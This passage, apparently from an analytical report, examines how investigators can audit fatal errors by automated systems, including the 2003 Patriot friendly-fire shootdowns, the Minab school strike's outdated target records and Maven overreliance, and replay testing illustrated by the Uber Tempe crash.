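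This partly resembles the Dhahran audit, because an investigator who has the criteria and the aircraft's flight path can show that the rule applied. But reading the code isn't enough to show that the rule was a bad one, because that depends on which missiles Iraq had and how many friendly aircraft would be returning through the same airspace.

The IFF failure had causes in both the aircraft and the battery. The battery sent an encrypted Mode 4 query and got no answer. The board concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that produced no warning in the cockpit. It believed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code called Mode 1, but the battery did not have the Mode 1 codes loaded. The board thought this might be because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from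 the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It also thought that a better picture of the surrounding airspace would have made the battery's crew more likely to recognise the Tornado.

The crew were fully trained and followed their rules of engagement, but the board counted both the training and the rules among the causes. Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and they practised against generic threats more than against false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. It is unclear how long they had. The Ministry of Defence gives about a minute for the decision, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than 10 seconds. The Cove puts three minutes between the classification and the aircraft's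 destruction. These figures may measure different intervals, and only the battery's records could settle the question.

US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the Tornado's failed transponder and found no negligence, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). But on the same day in London, Caplin (2004), a defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame, and named the wide criteria and weak rules of engagement as well as the IFF.

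The second shootdown killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, on 2 April. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, explains in *Patriot Wars* how a precaution taken after the Tornado shootdown contributed to this one. Units had left the system in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired. Interference between radars then produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant them to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher would fire at once, and one did. The interceptor's seeker searched for the missile and found White's F/A-18 instead.

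The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's finding that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley also wrote in 2007 that the system misclassified the F/A-18, but he later wrote that the track was false from the start. An auditor would look for the cause of a misclassification in the classification criteria, and for the cause of a false track in the code that turns radar echoes into tracks. The public summary of the investigation didn't explain the misidentification, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

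The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, reviewed both shootdowns and a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery. It said there was often too little data to establish exact causes, but it did identify general ones. Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. Patriot's operation was also largely automatic, and its operators had learned to trust the software. That would make sense under a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

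With some 60 Patriot units in the field, the panel estimated that possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If there were three million and the software mislabelled one in a million, it would still have classified a friendly aircraft as a missile about three times, a third of the number of real missiles. Classification criteria that do very well in tests with mostly enemy missiles can therefore be dangerous when most of the objects in the sky are friendly aircraft.

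The Army already had evidence of the problem in its files. Hawley reviewed 20 years of assessments and test reports on how soldiers worked with Patriot. Operational tests had shown that the system misclassified aircraft, but software upgrades never fully fixed this, and operators' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that crews would catch the errors and never tested whether they could. Reviewers often dismissed such problems as training issues that could be fixed later, and most were never fixed. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for defending against nuclear missiles, and the first guidance to Patriot units was not to use it. These records are strong evidence that the Army had been warned, and they count in favour of the two crews, who had not been warned.

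The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires an operator to consent to each engagement (*Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). During a test of a software upgrade meant to correct the faults of 2003, Hawley's team still saw simulated friendly-fire incidents, and the conditions that lead to them, far too often.

### When there is no rule to read

*Algorithmic Fratricide* (Small Wars Journal, 2025) links the Tornado case to current systems, in which the source of a similar misclassification could lie in training data and model weights. If Patriot had used a learned model to identify missiles, the RAF board could not have read its criteria and called them too broad. The board would have had to judge the model indirectly, from its training data, its test results and the conditions in which its developers said it would work.

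Training records should show where the examples came from, how old they were, who labelled them and what was missing. The closest equivalent to Patriot's broad criteria would be a training set with missiles from all over the world but hardly any friendly jets descending with a failed IFF. Such a gap would be a good lead, but it wouldn't prove the cause, because models sometimes classify rare cases correctly and get common ones wrong.

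Test results are more direct, but a single accuracy figure can hide the failure that matters. A classifier might get 9,900 of 10,000 test cases right, yet mistake 12 of the 40 friendly jets descending without IFF for missiles. The developer could truthfully report 99 per cent accuracy, even though the classifier was wrong in 30 per cent of cases like the one that killed the Tornado's crew. The auditor therefore needs results for each kind of object and each set of conditions, with the number of cases in each.

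A small number of tests cannot rule out a substantial error rate, even if the model passes them all. If a model makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, its true error rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95 per cent confidence level. After forty tests without an error, the rate could therefore be about 7 per cent. To show that a model mislabels fewer than one friendly aircraft in a million, a developer would need about three million tests without an error, all under conditions that resemble those of real operations. At Dhahran, by contrast, a few instructions in the code were enough to predict the timing error after any number of hours of operation.

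An auditor can use the stated operating conditions to check whether the armed force used the model where its developers expected it to work. The conditions might specify the sensor, the range of altitudes, the weather, the region and the types of aircraft. Civilian developers often publish some of this in a "model card", a short document that also gives intended uses and known weaknesses. A vague condition such as "not for use in poor visibility" is of little use. It has the same defect as the Army's warning about very long run times, because a crew can't tell when they have exceeded the limit.

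An autonomous system that uses a learned model still keeps time with ordinary code, so a clock error there would be just as provable as the one in the Patriot missile system. Blaming the model before checking for such an error would be a mistake.

Design documents are hardest to rely on when a system keeps learning after delivery. Most models stop learning before then, so one set of test results can describe every copy until the next update. If a model adjusts itself in service, its test report may describe a version that no longer exists, and weapons that were identical at the factory could behave differently after a month in different places. Patriot's software was modified six times during the 1991 conflict, but the people who wrote those changes could explain what each was for. When a model adjusts itself, investigators have no programmer to ask about the change.

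If a model keeps learning after delivery, the developer can make it easier to audit by saving a dated copy after each change, restricting what it can learn, and repeating the tests when its behaviour moves outside set bounds. Changes to the model may also call for a new legal review of the weapon. Without a saved copy from the day of the incident, an auditor can describe the model the armed force bought and the one it has now, but may be unable to examine the one that selected the target.

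## Written target conclusions and the Minab school strike

The crew of USS Vincennes had seven minutes to decide and wrote almost nothing down. Staff who plan an attack on a building may have years, and they leave a file with dates, names and sources. The most important part of the file is the written target conclusion. On the day of the Minab strike, American intelligence records still listed the school, in southern Iran, as part of a military base. The missiles apparently went where planners had aimed them, so an audit of the strike must mainly examine the file.

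### How staff write up a target

Analysts base a target file on the site's database record, which may be very old. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that US Central Command, the US military headquarters for the Middle East, maintains a target list that the United States compiled over decades.

Analysts need to revalidate an old list by checking at intervals that each site still has the same function. If one site in a hundred changed use each year, about 96 of every 1,000 entries would be wrong after ten years without revalidation, even if all of them had been right at the start.

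Before a strike, planners also estimate collateral damage, meaning how many civilians the chosen weapon is likely to kill or injure. The estimate depends heavily on the target's recorded function. If the file describes the building as a barracks, planners will treat the people inside as military and look for civilians mainly in nearby houses. Even a careful estimate for a misidentified school could therefore be close to zero.

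Albergotti's sources, mostly former military officials, say that reviewers normally look at each target in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, in addition to the lawyer and the commander. Unless one of these people goes back to the images, they all take the building's function from the original record. The finished file may then contain a revalidation, a damage estimate, a legal opinion and a commander's signature that all depend on one analyst's reading of one photograph.

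### What a target file proves

The entries in this table come from an invented file on an invented barracks.

| Entry | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Function: barracks. Entered 2 June 2012 by analyst 417 | Someone using that account made this assertion on that date | Whether it was true, then or later |
| Source: satellite image, 14 May 2012 | What the analyst cited, and its age | Whether the image supports the conclusion, and whether later images contradict it |
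| Last reviewed: 3 November 2025 | Someone recorded a review that day | What the reviewer looked at |
| Legal review: no objection | A lawyer accepted the file as it stood | Whether the lawyer had any means of learning that the function was wrong |
| Approved by the commander | The commander authorised the attack | Whether the commander read the file or believed it |

An auditor should compare the dates first. This file looks four months old to someone planning an attack in March 2026 because its most recent date is the review date, but the only observation in it is almost 14 years old.

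Investigators need records from outside the file to find out whether anyone checked the conclusion. The database may log who opened which image and for how long, and the satellite agency may have a record of requests for new pictures. If the reviewer closed the entry after 40 seconds without opening an image, the review date is little evidence of a check. Messages sent at the time are the best evidence of what people believed, since anyone interviewed afterwards knows how the strike ended.

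It is harder to show that a commander relied on the file. The commander may have approved the strike because of an unrecorded phone call, or approved a whole list without checking each entry. Investigators also need the file as it was on the day of approval. If the database overwrites old values, a well-meant correction after the strike can destroy the evidence of what the planners saw.

### Copies and summaries

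A target conclusion is more convincing when several organisations have reached it separately, but often they have copied it from one another. Suppose an analyst writes in 2012 that a building is a barracks. A regional headquarters copies the statement into its own assessment in 2016, and an allied intelligence service repeats it from that assessment in a 2018 report. An officer who searches for the building in 2026 finds the same conclusion in documents from three organisations, although all three rest on the 2012 statement.

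Suppose the officer starts with even odds that the building is a barracks, and an independent report of a barracks is four times as likely if the building is one as if it isn't. Three independent reports would raise the odds to 64 to 1 (4 × 4 × 4), a probability of about 98 per cent. If two of the reports are copies of the other, they add nothing, and the odds are only 4 to 1, or 80 per cent. An officer who treated the copies as independent would put the risk of error at about one in 65 when it is one in five.

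Auditors should therefore trace each statement back to an observation, such as a photograph or a witness, and count the observations instead of the documents. They can often spot copies by coordinates that match to the last decimal place, a shared spelling mistake, or a footnote that cites only another assessment. They should not count a statement as separate evidence if nobody recorded where it came from.

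Language models can condense hundreds of reports into a paragraph, but their summaries can be difficult to audit. If a model received the 2012 assessment, the two copies, and a 2019 comment that the courtyard now has playground markings, it might write "Multiple reports identify the site as a barracks." That sentence is accurate, but it omits the age of the evidence and the one conflicting comment, and the summary carries today's date. To make such a summary auditable, the software has to attach a source and an observation date to every claim. The auditor also needs the exact set of documents the model received, because a model cannot summarise a comment stored in a system it cannot access.

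According to Albergotti, language models such as Anthropic's Claude already scan and summarise documents and supply material to the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude works with Maven to identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. Neither account describes a machine-written summary of the Minab site, so it would be a mistake to assume that one caused the error.

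### The strike and the number of dead

The news agency AP used video, satellite images and interviews to reconstruct the morning of the strike, a Saturday, which is a school day in Iran. Teachers heard that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40 and started calling parents to collect their children. Some children had left and others were still waiting when munitions hit at least five buildings in the compound and the school collapsed. AP could not establish how many hit the school itself. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles did. The article relays a Bloomberg investigation published in September, which relied on unnamed officials.

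By 11 March, The New York Times had reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible for the strike. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible, but also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

The best-documented death toll comes from Airwars, a research group in London. AP reports that Airwars established the names of 157 of the dead: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 members of the school's staff. Airwars puts the full total between 157 and 168. Other counts differ:

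- AP gives the Iranian state media toll as 168. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, a CNN report, attributes to state media a count of 168 children and 14 adults, which would exceed the Airwars range.
- The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran counted more than 150 dead, about 120 of them children, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026).
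- O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156 dead, including 120 children.
- Two American reports from March were higher than most later counts. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165, and a Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave at least 175.

### The building and its record

The school building once belonged to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Just Security, it was physically separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, when a fence went up, the watchtowers came down, and three public entrances opened. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. Bloomberg dates the separation slightly later, with the dividing walls and separate entrances apparently finished by 2017. A satellite image from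 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had its own website and appeared on Google Maps.

Sources disagree about how much an analyst should have noticed. Albergotti describes the changes in the satellite images as subtle, and reports that reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the label. The UN mission considered the school clearly identifiable. A football pitch alone is weak evidence of a school, since soldiers play football too, but playground markings and public entrances make the evidence much stronger. Missing the website and the map listing is harder to excuse, because finding them required no skill in reading satellite images.

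Just Security reports that in February 2026 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence agency, still coded the school building as part of the military installation. Officers at Central Command reportedly used this outdated coding to create coordinates for the strike, without checking it against current images or intelligence. The failure to check may be misapplied judgement in addition to the data fault, depending on what the officers knew about the age of the coding and how much time they had.

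### The analyst's note and the bypassed warnings

According to Torpey's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, one analyst noticed "changes" at the site as early as 2019 and recorded remarks about them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The remarks never reached the people who planned the strike. An unnamed US official gave AP a similar account, but said the analyst had identified the building as a school. A remark about a new wall, for example, should have prompted someone to check the site again, while a remark that the building was a school should have led to its removal from the target list. The exact wording of the note therefore matters a great deal, and a published inquiry could quote it.

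Investigators would want to know whether this analyst also filed a data change request, the 2016 targeting manual's procedure for correcting another office's record, and who received it if so. The technology news site The Decoder adds that the DIA was late in moving from the main database, the Modernized Integrated Database, to its successor, MARS. When Bloomberg asked, the agency did not directly address the database flaws or the delay, but emphasized how thorough its analysts are.

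The note shows that the information was somewhere in the American system seven years before the strike, but not that anyone who chose or approved the target had it. The official cited by AP said that the target developers did not know the building was a school, and the other accounts don't contradict this.

In July CNN reported, citing three unnamed sources, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) relays the sources' account of messages to senior officials that the intelligence "needed to be re-vetted". Commanders reportedly added the targets to a strike list anyway, shortly before the attack. Two of the sources attributed this to "expediency" in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

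If this is right, the commanders knew that the data were old, but not necessarily that they were about to hit a school. It also matters how specific the warnings were. A warning attached to the Minab record would have given someone a reason to order a new look at that building. If thousands of records carried the same warning, a commander would have learned only that an unknown number were wrong, and would have had to delay much of the list or accept the risk. Press reports describe the warnings in general terms, but the databases and messages should show how many records carried them.

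Several outlets carried this story, including The New Arab in *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), but all relied on CNN's three sources. Counting each article as separate confirmation would repeat the mistake of the officer with three copies of one assessment. The AP and Bloomberg accounts of the 2019 note look more independent of each other, though the same official could have spoken to both.

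### The "humans, not AI" account

Within days of the strike, commentators suspected that artificial intelligence was to blame. The New York Times reported on 11 March that officials thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause and human error was more likely. A week later, Albergotti's sources made a more detailed case for human error. They said a fixed military compound would have been a "deliberate" target, which staff select in advance from intelligence and satellite images, and that the military was using AI mainly to identify unknown or moving targets. According to them, people had built the target list and had either missed the public information about the school or failed to enter it in the database.

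Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can search far more material than a team of analysts. A simple internet search might have been enough to catch it. Software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel was also available, but analysts normally used it only after a human reviewer had flagged something odd.

This account explains well where the false record came from. The label dated from before the building was separated from the base, which fits Bloomberg's later report that the records already listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff entered it into Maven. The account explains less well why nobody caught the error in 2026. Albergotti wrote it about a month before investigators submitted their findings, and many of the sources were former officials who described how targeting normally works but could not say whether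 anyone had asked for a computer comparison of the Minab images.

### The overreliance account

Maven is a Palantir product that brings satellite images, other intelligence and strike planning into one program. Unnamed officials told Bloomberg that staff fed the Minab site into it along with other candidates, and that the site came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken. The officials said some personnel at Central Command trusted the system too much. They expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, although it is unclear why.

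The word "recommended" could mislead readers about Maven's role. The site was already on a list when staff entered it into the system, so Maven did not discover it. Maven may have ranked the site by its supposed military value, matched it with a weapon, or done something closer to judging whether it was a valid target. An officer who saw the site high on a ranked list might have taken its rank as a sign that the intelligence was good, even if the ranking did not account for the intelligence's age. Investigators would need the ranking method and the screen the officer saw to judge whether this misunderstanding was reasonable.

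Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government had primary responsibility for the quality of the data. That answers who had to keep the Minab record accurate, but not whether Palantir or the military had given users reason to expect a check that did not exist. The best evidence would be prewar training material, user manuals and demonstrations, together with interviews with users about where they got the idea.

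A person familiar with the work said that after the strike Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and that these had already caught some anomalies. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* reports that Central Command also tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. These changes suggest that an automatic check was technically possible, though they don't prove that the earlier product was defective. Investigators still need to ask whether anyone had requested such a check before February. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

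The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have proposed automatically checking targets against public services such as Google Maps and sending any conflict to a person for review. This would probably have caught the Minab error. It would also produce false alarms, and an enemy who knew about it could list a barracks as a school, so a reviewer would still have to decide each case.

In both accounts, people created the false record and failed to correct it. The accounts differ on whether Maven made the failure more likely, which depends on how staff used the hours they once spent on a list. Maven's faster process removed a safeguard if they had spent part of that time looking at recent images, but only clerical work if they had mostly copied details from one program to another. The overreliance account deserves more weight than early speculation about AI because it comes from people involved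 in or familiar with the military's inquiry. But they spoke anonymously, and some may have preferred to see the blame shared with a contractor. Palantir also has an obvious interest in where the blame falls.

CNN's report complicates the overreliance account. If the databases already carried warnings about old intelligence, some staff had been told about the problem independently of Maven. The warnings may have reached senior commanders but not the people using the software. Maven may also have imported the records without the warnings, so that its users would not have seen them. Investigators could test this second possibility by comparing the database entry with the Maven display for the same date.

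### Other checks before the strike

Several other people could have caught the error, whatever Maven did.

| Check | How it should have helped | What sources report |
|---|---|---|
| No-strike list, the Pentagon's record of protected places such as schools and hospitals | A planner would find the school on it | Wes Bryant, who worked in the office that updated it, told AP that the list was known to be out of date and that staff cuts had stopped the updating |
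| Legal review | Lawyers would have a known school removed from the target list | The target developers did not know that it was a school, according to AP's unnamed official |
| Recheck 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Reviewers could notice an anomaly and ask for a computer comparison of images | Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone asked for one |
| Civilian-harm staff at Central Command | Specialists would look for civilians at the site | The team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the site, according to Bloomberg's officials |

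The lawyers depended on the target file, so they were likely to repeat its mistake. The no-strike list was potentially a more useful check because its entries could come from different sources, and a current list might have contradicted the file. Bryant, one of the few critics with inside experience who spoke under his own name, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards".

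American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, and Bloomberg's sources said that the pace reduced the time for additional confirmation. But most fixed targets had been on file for years, and reviewers could have rechecked them long before the war. The rush better explains why nobody looked at the building in the last days of February than why nobody rechecked it in the previous ten years.

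### The inquiry as evidence

Cohen's sources told CNN that military analysts finished the first two stages of the battle damage assessment within a week of the strike. These stages cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target, and their results indicated that the United States had struck the school. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and other intelligence. The sources called this unprecedented for a strike of such importance.

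The sources also said why: senior leaders did not want a repeat of 2025. That year a third-stage DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities, and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official instead told CNN that the formal investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because the case needed someone with no connection to the agencies involved in the strike. That explanation has some force, since the DIA had supplied the faulty coding and would have been reviewing its own work. But one of CNN's sources said that the two could have run at the same time, with the DIA's review used as evidence rather than as a verdict on fault.

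The Pentagon gave the formal investigation to a general from outside Central Command. The investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. The official explained the delay after that by saying the failures needed further examination, because they went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Others told CNN that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with service members and let only a handful of officers see them. If so, the people still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the interviews.

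Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported on 13 July that members of Congress wanted the findings made public. About two dozen Democratic senators had written to ask for an unclassified account. After an American drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility and describe what had happened. In the Minab case, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told reporters only that the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right".

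The UN mission published its own report in September. It found that the United States had aimed at the school building, and rejected the idea that a missile meant for the base next door had gone astray. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as intentional targeting of a school, which could suggest that the planners knew the building was a school. The mission concluded more narrowly that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and had acted recklessly, and on that basis classed the strike as a war crime.

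Images of the damage can support the finding about where the missiles were aimed. Recklessness is harder to establish from outside because it concerns what people knew about the risk. The mission agreed with civil society groups that outdated intelligence was the most likely explanation, and it could cite years of public information about the school. The target file and the warnings that CNN described would be much more direct evidence and could strengthen or weaken the mission's conclusion. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the military's report had been nearly complete for months. According to O'Connor, the Pentagon had still not released the findings on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

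## Re-running the system on the recorded inputs

The Minab target file can show what planners recorded, but not whether Maven would still have recommended the site if the record had included the analyst's 2019 note. To find out, investigators could run the same version of Maven once on the original record and once with the note added. The first run would be a replay, which means running the same version of a system again on its recorded inputs. The second would be a counterfactual test, which is a replay with one factor changed to see whether the outcome changes.

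### The steps of a replay

1. Preserve the system as it stood when it made the decision: the software version, any learned model, the settings and thresholds, and the contents of every database it consulted. If the system uses random numbers, keep the seed, the number that starts the random sequence.
2. Feed in the recorded inputs in their original order and with their original timing.
3. Check that the original output comes back. If the log shows a hostile label with a score of 0.83, the replay should give the same label and score.
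4. Change one factor, leave everything else alone, and run the system again.

Before running counterfactual tests, investigators should check that the copy reproduces the original output. If it doesn't, either the copy differs from the system that made the decision or that system received an input that nobody recorded. Both are worth knowing, but counterfactual tests on such a copy prove little.

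The preserved state has to include whatever the system carried over from earlier operation. If investigators had restarted Alpha Battery's Patriot system to replay the Dhahran attack, it would probably have tracked the Scud, because a restart resets the clock.

### The but-for test

Lawyers commonly treat a factor as a cause of harm if the harm would not have happened "but for" that factor. For software, an investigator can check this directly with a counterfactual test, by re-running the system without the factor and seeing whether the outcome still occurs.

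The but-for test fails when two causes would each have been enough. Suppose a hypothetical system labels an aircraft hostile if it has not answered IFF or if it is outside every civil airway. An airliner with a broken transponder strays from its airway and meets both conditions. If the investigator restores only the IFF reply, the system still labels the airliner hostile. The same happens if the investigator only moves the airliner back into its airway. The test therefore implies that neither condition caused the label, which is wrong.

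Legal scholars use the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set") for such cases. A factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome, and the set would not have been enough without it. The missing reply was enough alone, so it passes, and so does the position outside the airway. To find such causes by replay, an investigator has to change factors in combination, and the number of runs grows quickly. Ten factors allow ten single changes but 1,023 combinations.

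If the rule had required both conditions, restoring either one would have removed the label, so both would have passed the but-for test. A factor that passes the test is therefore not necessarily the only cause or the main one.

### An example with 1,000 replays

One replay of each condition is enough if the system always gives the same output for the same input, but investigators need many if part of the system is random. In this invented example, a partly random classifier has labelled an airliner hostile, and investigators replay each condition 1,000 times, using the same 1,000 random seeds for every condition.

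| Condition | Replays that give a hostile label |
|---|---|
| As recorded | 870 (87%) |
| Missing IFF reply restored | 40 (4%) |
| Threshold raised from 0.80 to 0.90 | 610 (61%) |

The system labelled the airliner hostile in 87 per cent of the re-runs, so this was its normal response to these inputs. If the figure had been 2 per cent, the label would have been a rare error, and investigators would want to know whether anyone had measured how often it happened.

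Restoring the IFF reply removes at least 830 of the 870 hostile labels, or 95 per cent. This is strong evidence that the system would not have labelled the airliner hostile if it had received a reply. It doesn't show why the reply was missing or whether the crew would have held fire.

The higher threshold removes only 260 of the 870, or 30 per cent. The lower threshold made the error more likely, but the system would probably have made it anyway. The comparison also does not show that 0.90 is the better setting. Investigators would have to replay recordings of real missiles to count how many more the system misses at the higher threshold.

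*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026), a proposal for auditing groups of AI agents, gives a formula for the number of replays needed. With *n* replays of each condition and an accepted risk of error α, each measured share may be off by up to ε = √(ln(4/α) ÷ 2*n*). An investigator should report a cause only if the fall between two conditions exceeds the smallest fall that matters by at least 2ε. For 1,000 replays and a 5 per cent risk, 2ε is about 9 percentage points, and the falls of 83 and 26 points are both well above this. For 100 replays, it is about 30 points, so the investigator could no longer report the effect of the threshold.

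### The test-car death in Tempe

A civilian road accident shows what investigators can do with a nearly complete record. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving system, and a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its final report as *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

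The car had recorded its sensor data, the labels it gave to objects, the paths it predicted for them and its own planned actions. One camera faced the driver. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical annex, identifies the software version as 2018.071.3p1. The investigators built this timeline using a playback of the sensor data that Uber supplied at their request.

| Seconds before impact | Label for the woman | Predicted path | System's response |
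|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
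| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |

The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The sensors had detected her in good time, but the software discarded an object's movement history whenever the object's label changed. It then predicted the path from the new label alone, assuming that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane and that unknown objects would stay where they were. The recorded positions show a person crossing the road, but the software repeatedly discarded the earlier ones. It also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never labelled her a pedestrian.

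The delay before braking was also part of the design. If avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very abrupt change in braking, the software held off braking for one second. Uber had added this pause because false alarms might otherwise cause violent manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but the system did not alert the driver when it began. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact.

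In one of several counterfactual tests that followed, Volvo simulated its own emergency braking, which Uber had switched off because the two sets of radars could interfere and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. The simulated car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her speed and direction, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. However, the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The NTSB also gives 43 mph as the highest speed at which this system could avoid or soften a collision with a pedestrian, and Uber's test car was going slightly faster until about a second before impact. The result is more convincing because, in a track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, a standard Volvo of the same model either missed a moving dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

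Uber ran the recorded sensor data through its September 2018 software. According to the company, the new version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and would have braked in time to prevent the crash. But the new version kept movement history, allowed for people crossing anywhere and had no braking delay, and Uber had made other changes too. The test therefore shows that the later software would have avoided the crash, but not which change was responsible. Stopping from 44 mph within 88 metres requires a deceleration of only a little over 2 metres per second squared. Braking that gentle would not have triggered the delay even in the old software, so the failure to recognise the pedestrian and predict her path probably mattered more than the delay. Running the old software with only the movement history restored would have been a cleaner test of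 that change's effect.

The investigators also asked what an attentive driver could have done. The woman appears on the dashboard video only about two seconds before impact. But NTSB staff who went to the site at the same hour found it much better lit than it looks in the video, so anyone who judged the driver from the recording would have been too lenient. The investigators used the road layout, the lighting, and braking tests to calculate that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds in which to start reacting and still prevent the crash.

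This driver's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down six seconds before impact and looked up with about one second left. She told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet, but its records show no interaction at that time.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of drivers, and its lack of measures against automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It had cameras facing its drivers but rarely reviewed the video, and investigators found no sign that it had ever checked this driver's. The other contributing factors were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired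 by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

On this evidence, an attentive driver, Volvo's braking system or the later software would each probably have prevented the death. The driver's inattention, the switched-off brakes and the software's design therefore all pass the but-for test. NTSB could not have weighed these rival causes by replay alone, because choosing the probable cause required judging what each party should have done.

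### What defeats a replay

The most common obstacle is missing inputs, as at Dhahran, where there was no recording to replay. Investigators can sometimes try a range of plausible inputs instead, as Volvo did with its 20 variations. If the outcome is the same for all of them, the missing data matter less.

Recorded inputs also stop being valid once the system behaves differently. If the Uber car had braked four seconds before impact, every later camera frame would have looked different, and only a simulator could supply those frames. A replay can show whether a ship's computer would have labelled an aircraft differently, but not how the ship's crew or the aircraft's pilot would then have acted.

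A simulator may differ from the field in ways that affect the result. *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* (Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) points out that a test dummy must represent real pedestrians, not just be detectable by the sensors. Otherwise, developers could tune a car to stop for the standard dummy while it still missed people in different clothes. A military system could likewise respond correctly to a simulated missile or friendly jet but fail with a real one, so investigators should first check that the simulator reproduces events whose outcome they already know.

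Language models add their own randomness because they usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can produce different answers. An operator can make the model always take the highest-scoring word instead, but small differences may remain because computers round off each addition. A long sum therefore depends slightly on the order of its terms, which can change when a server handles several requests together. A tiny difference may change one word and then everything after it. Du and Chen therefore fix the model and the random seed, and run their exact replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server.

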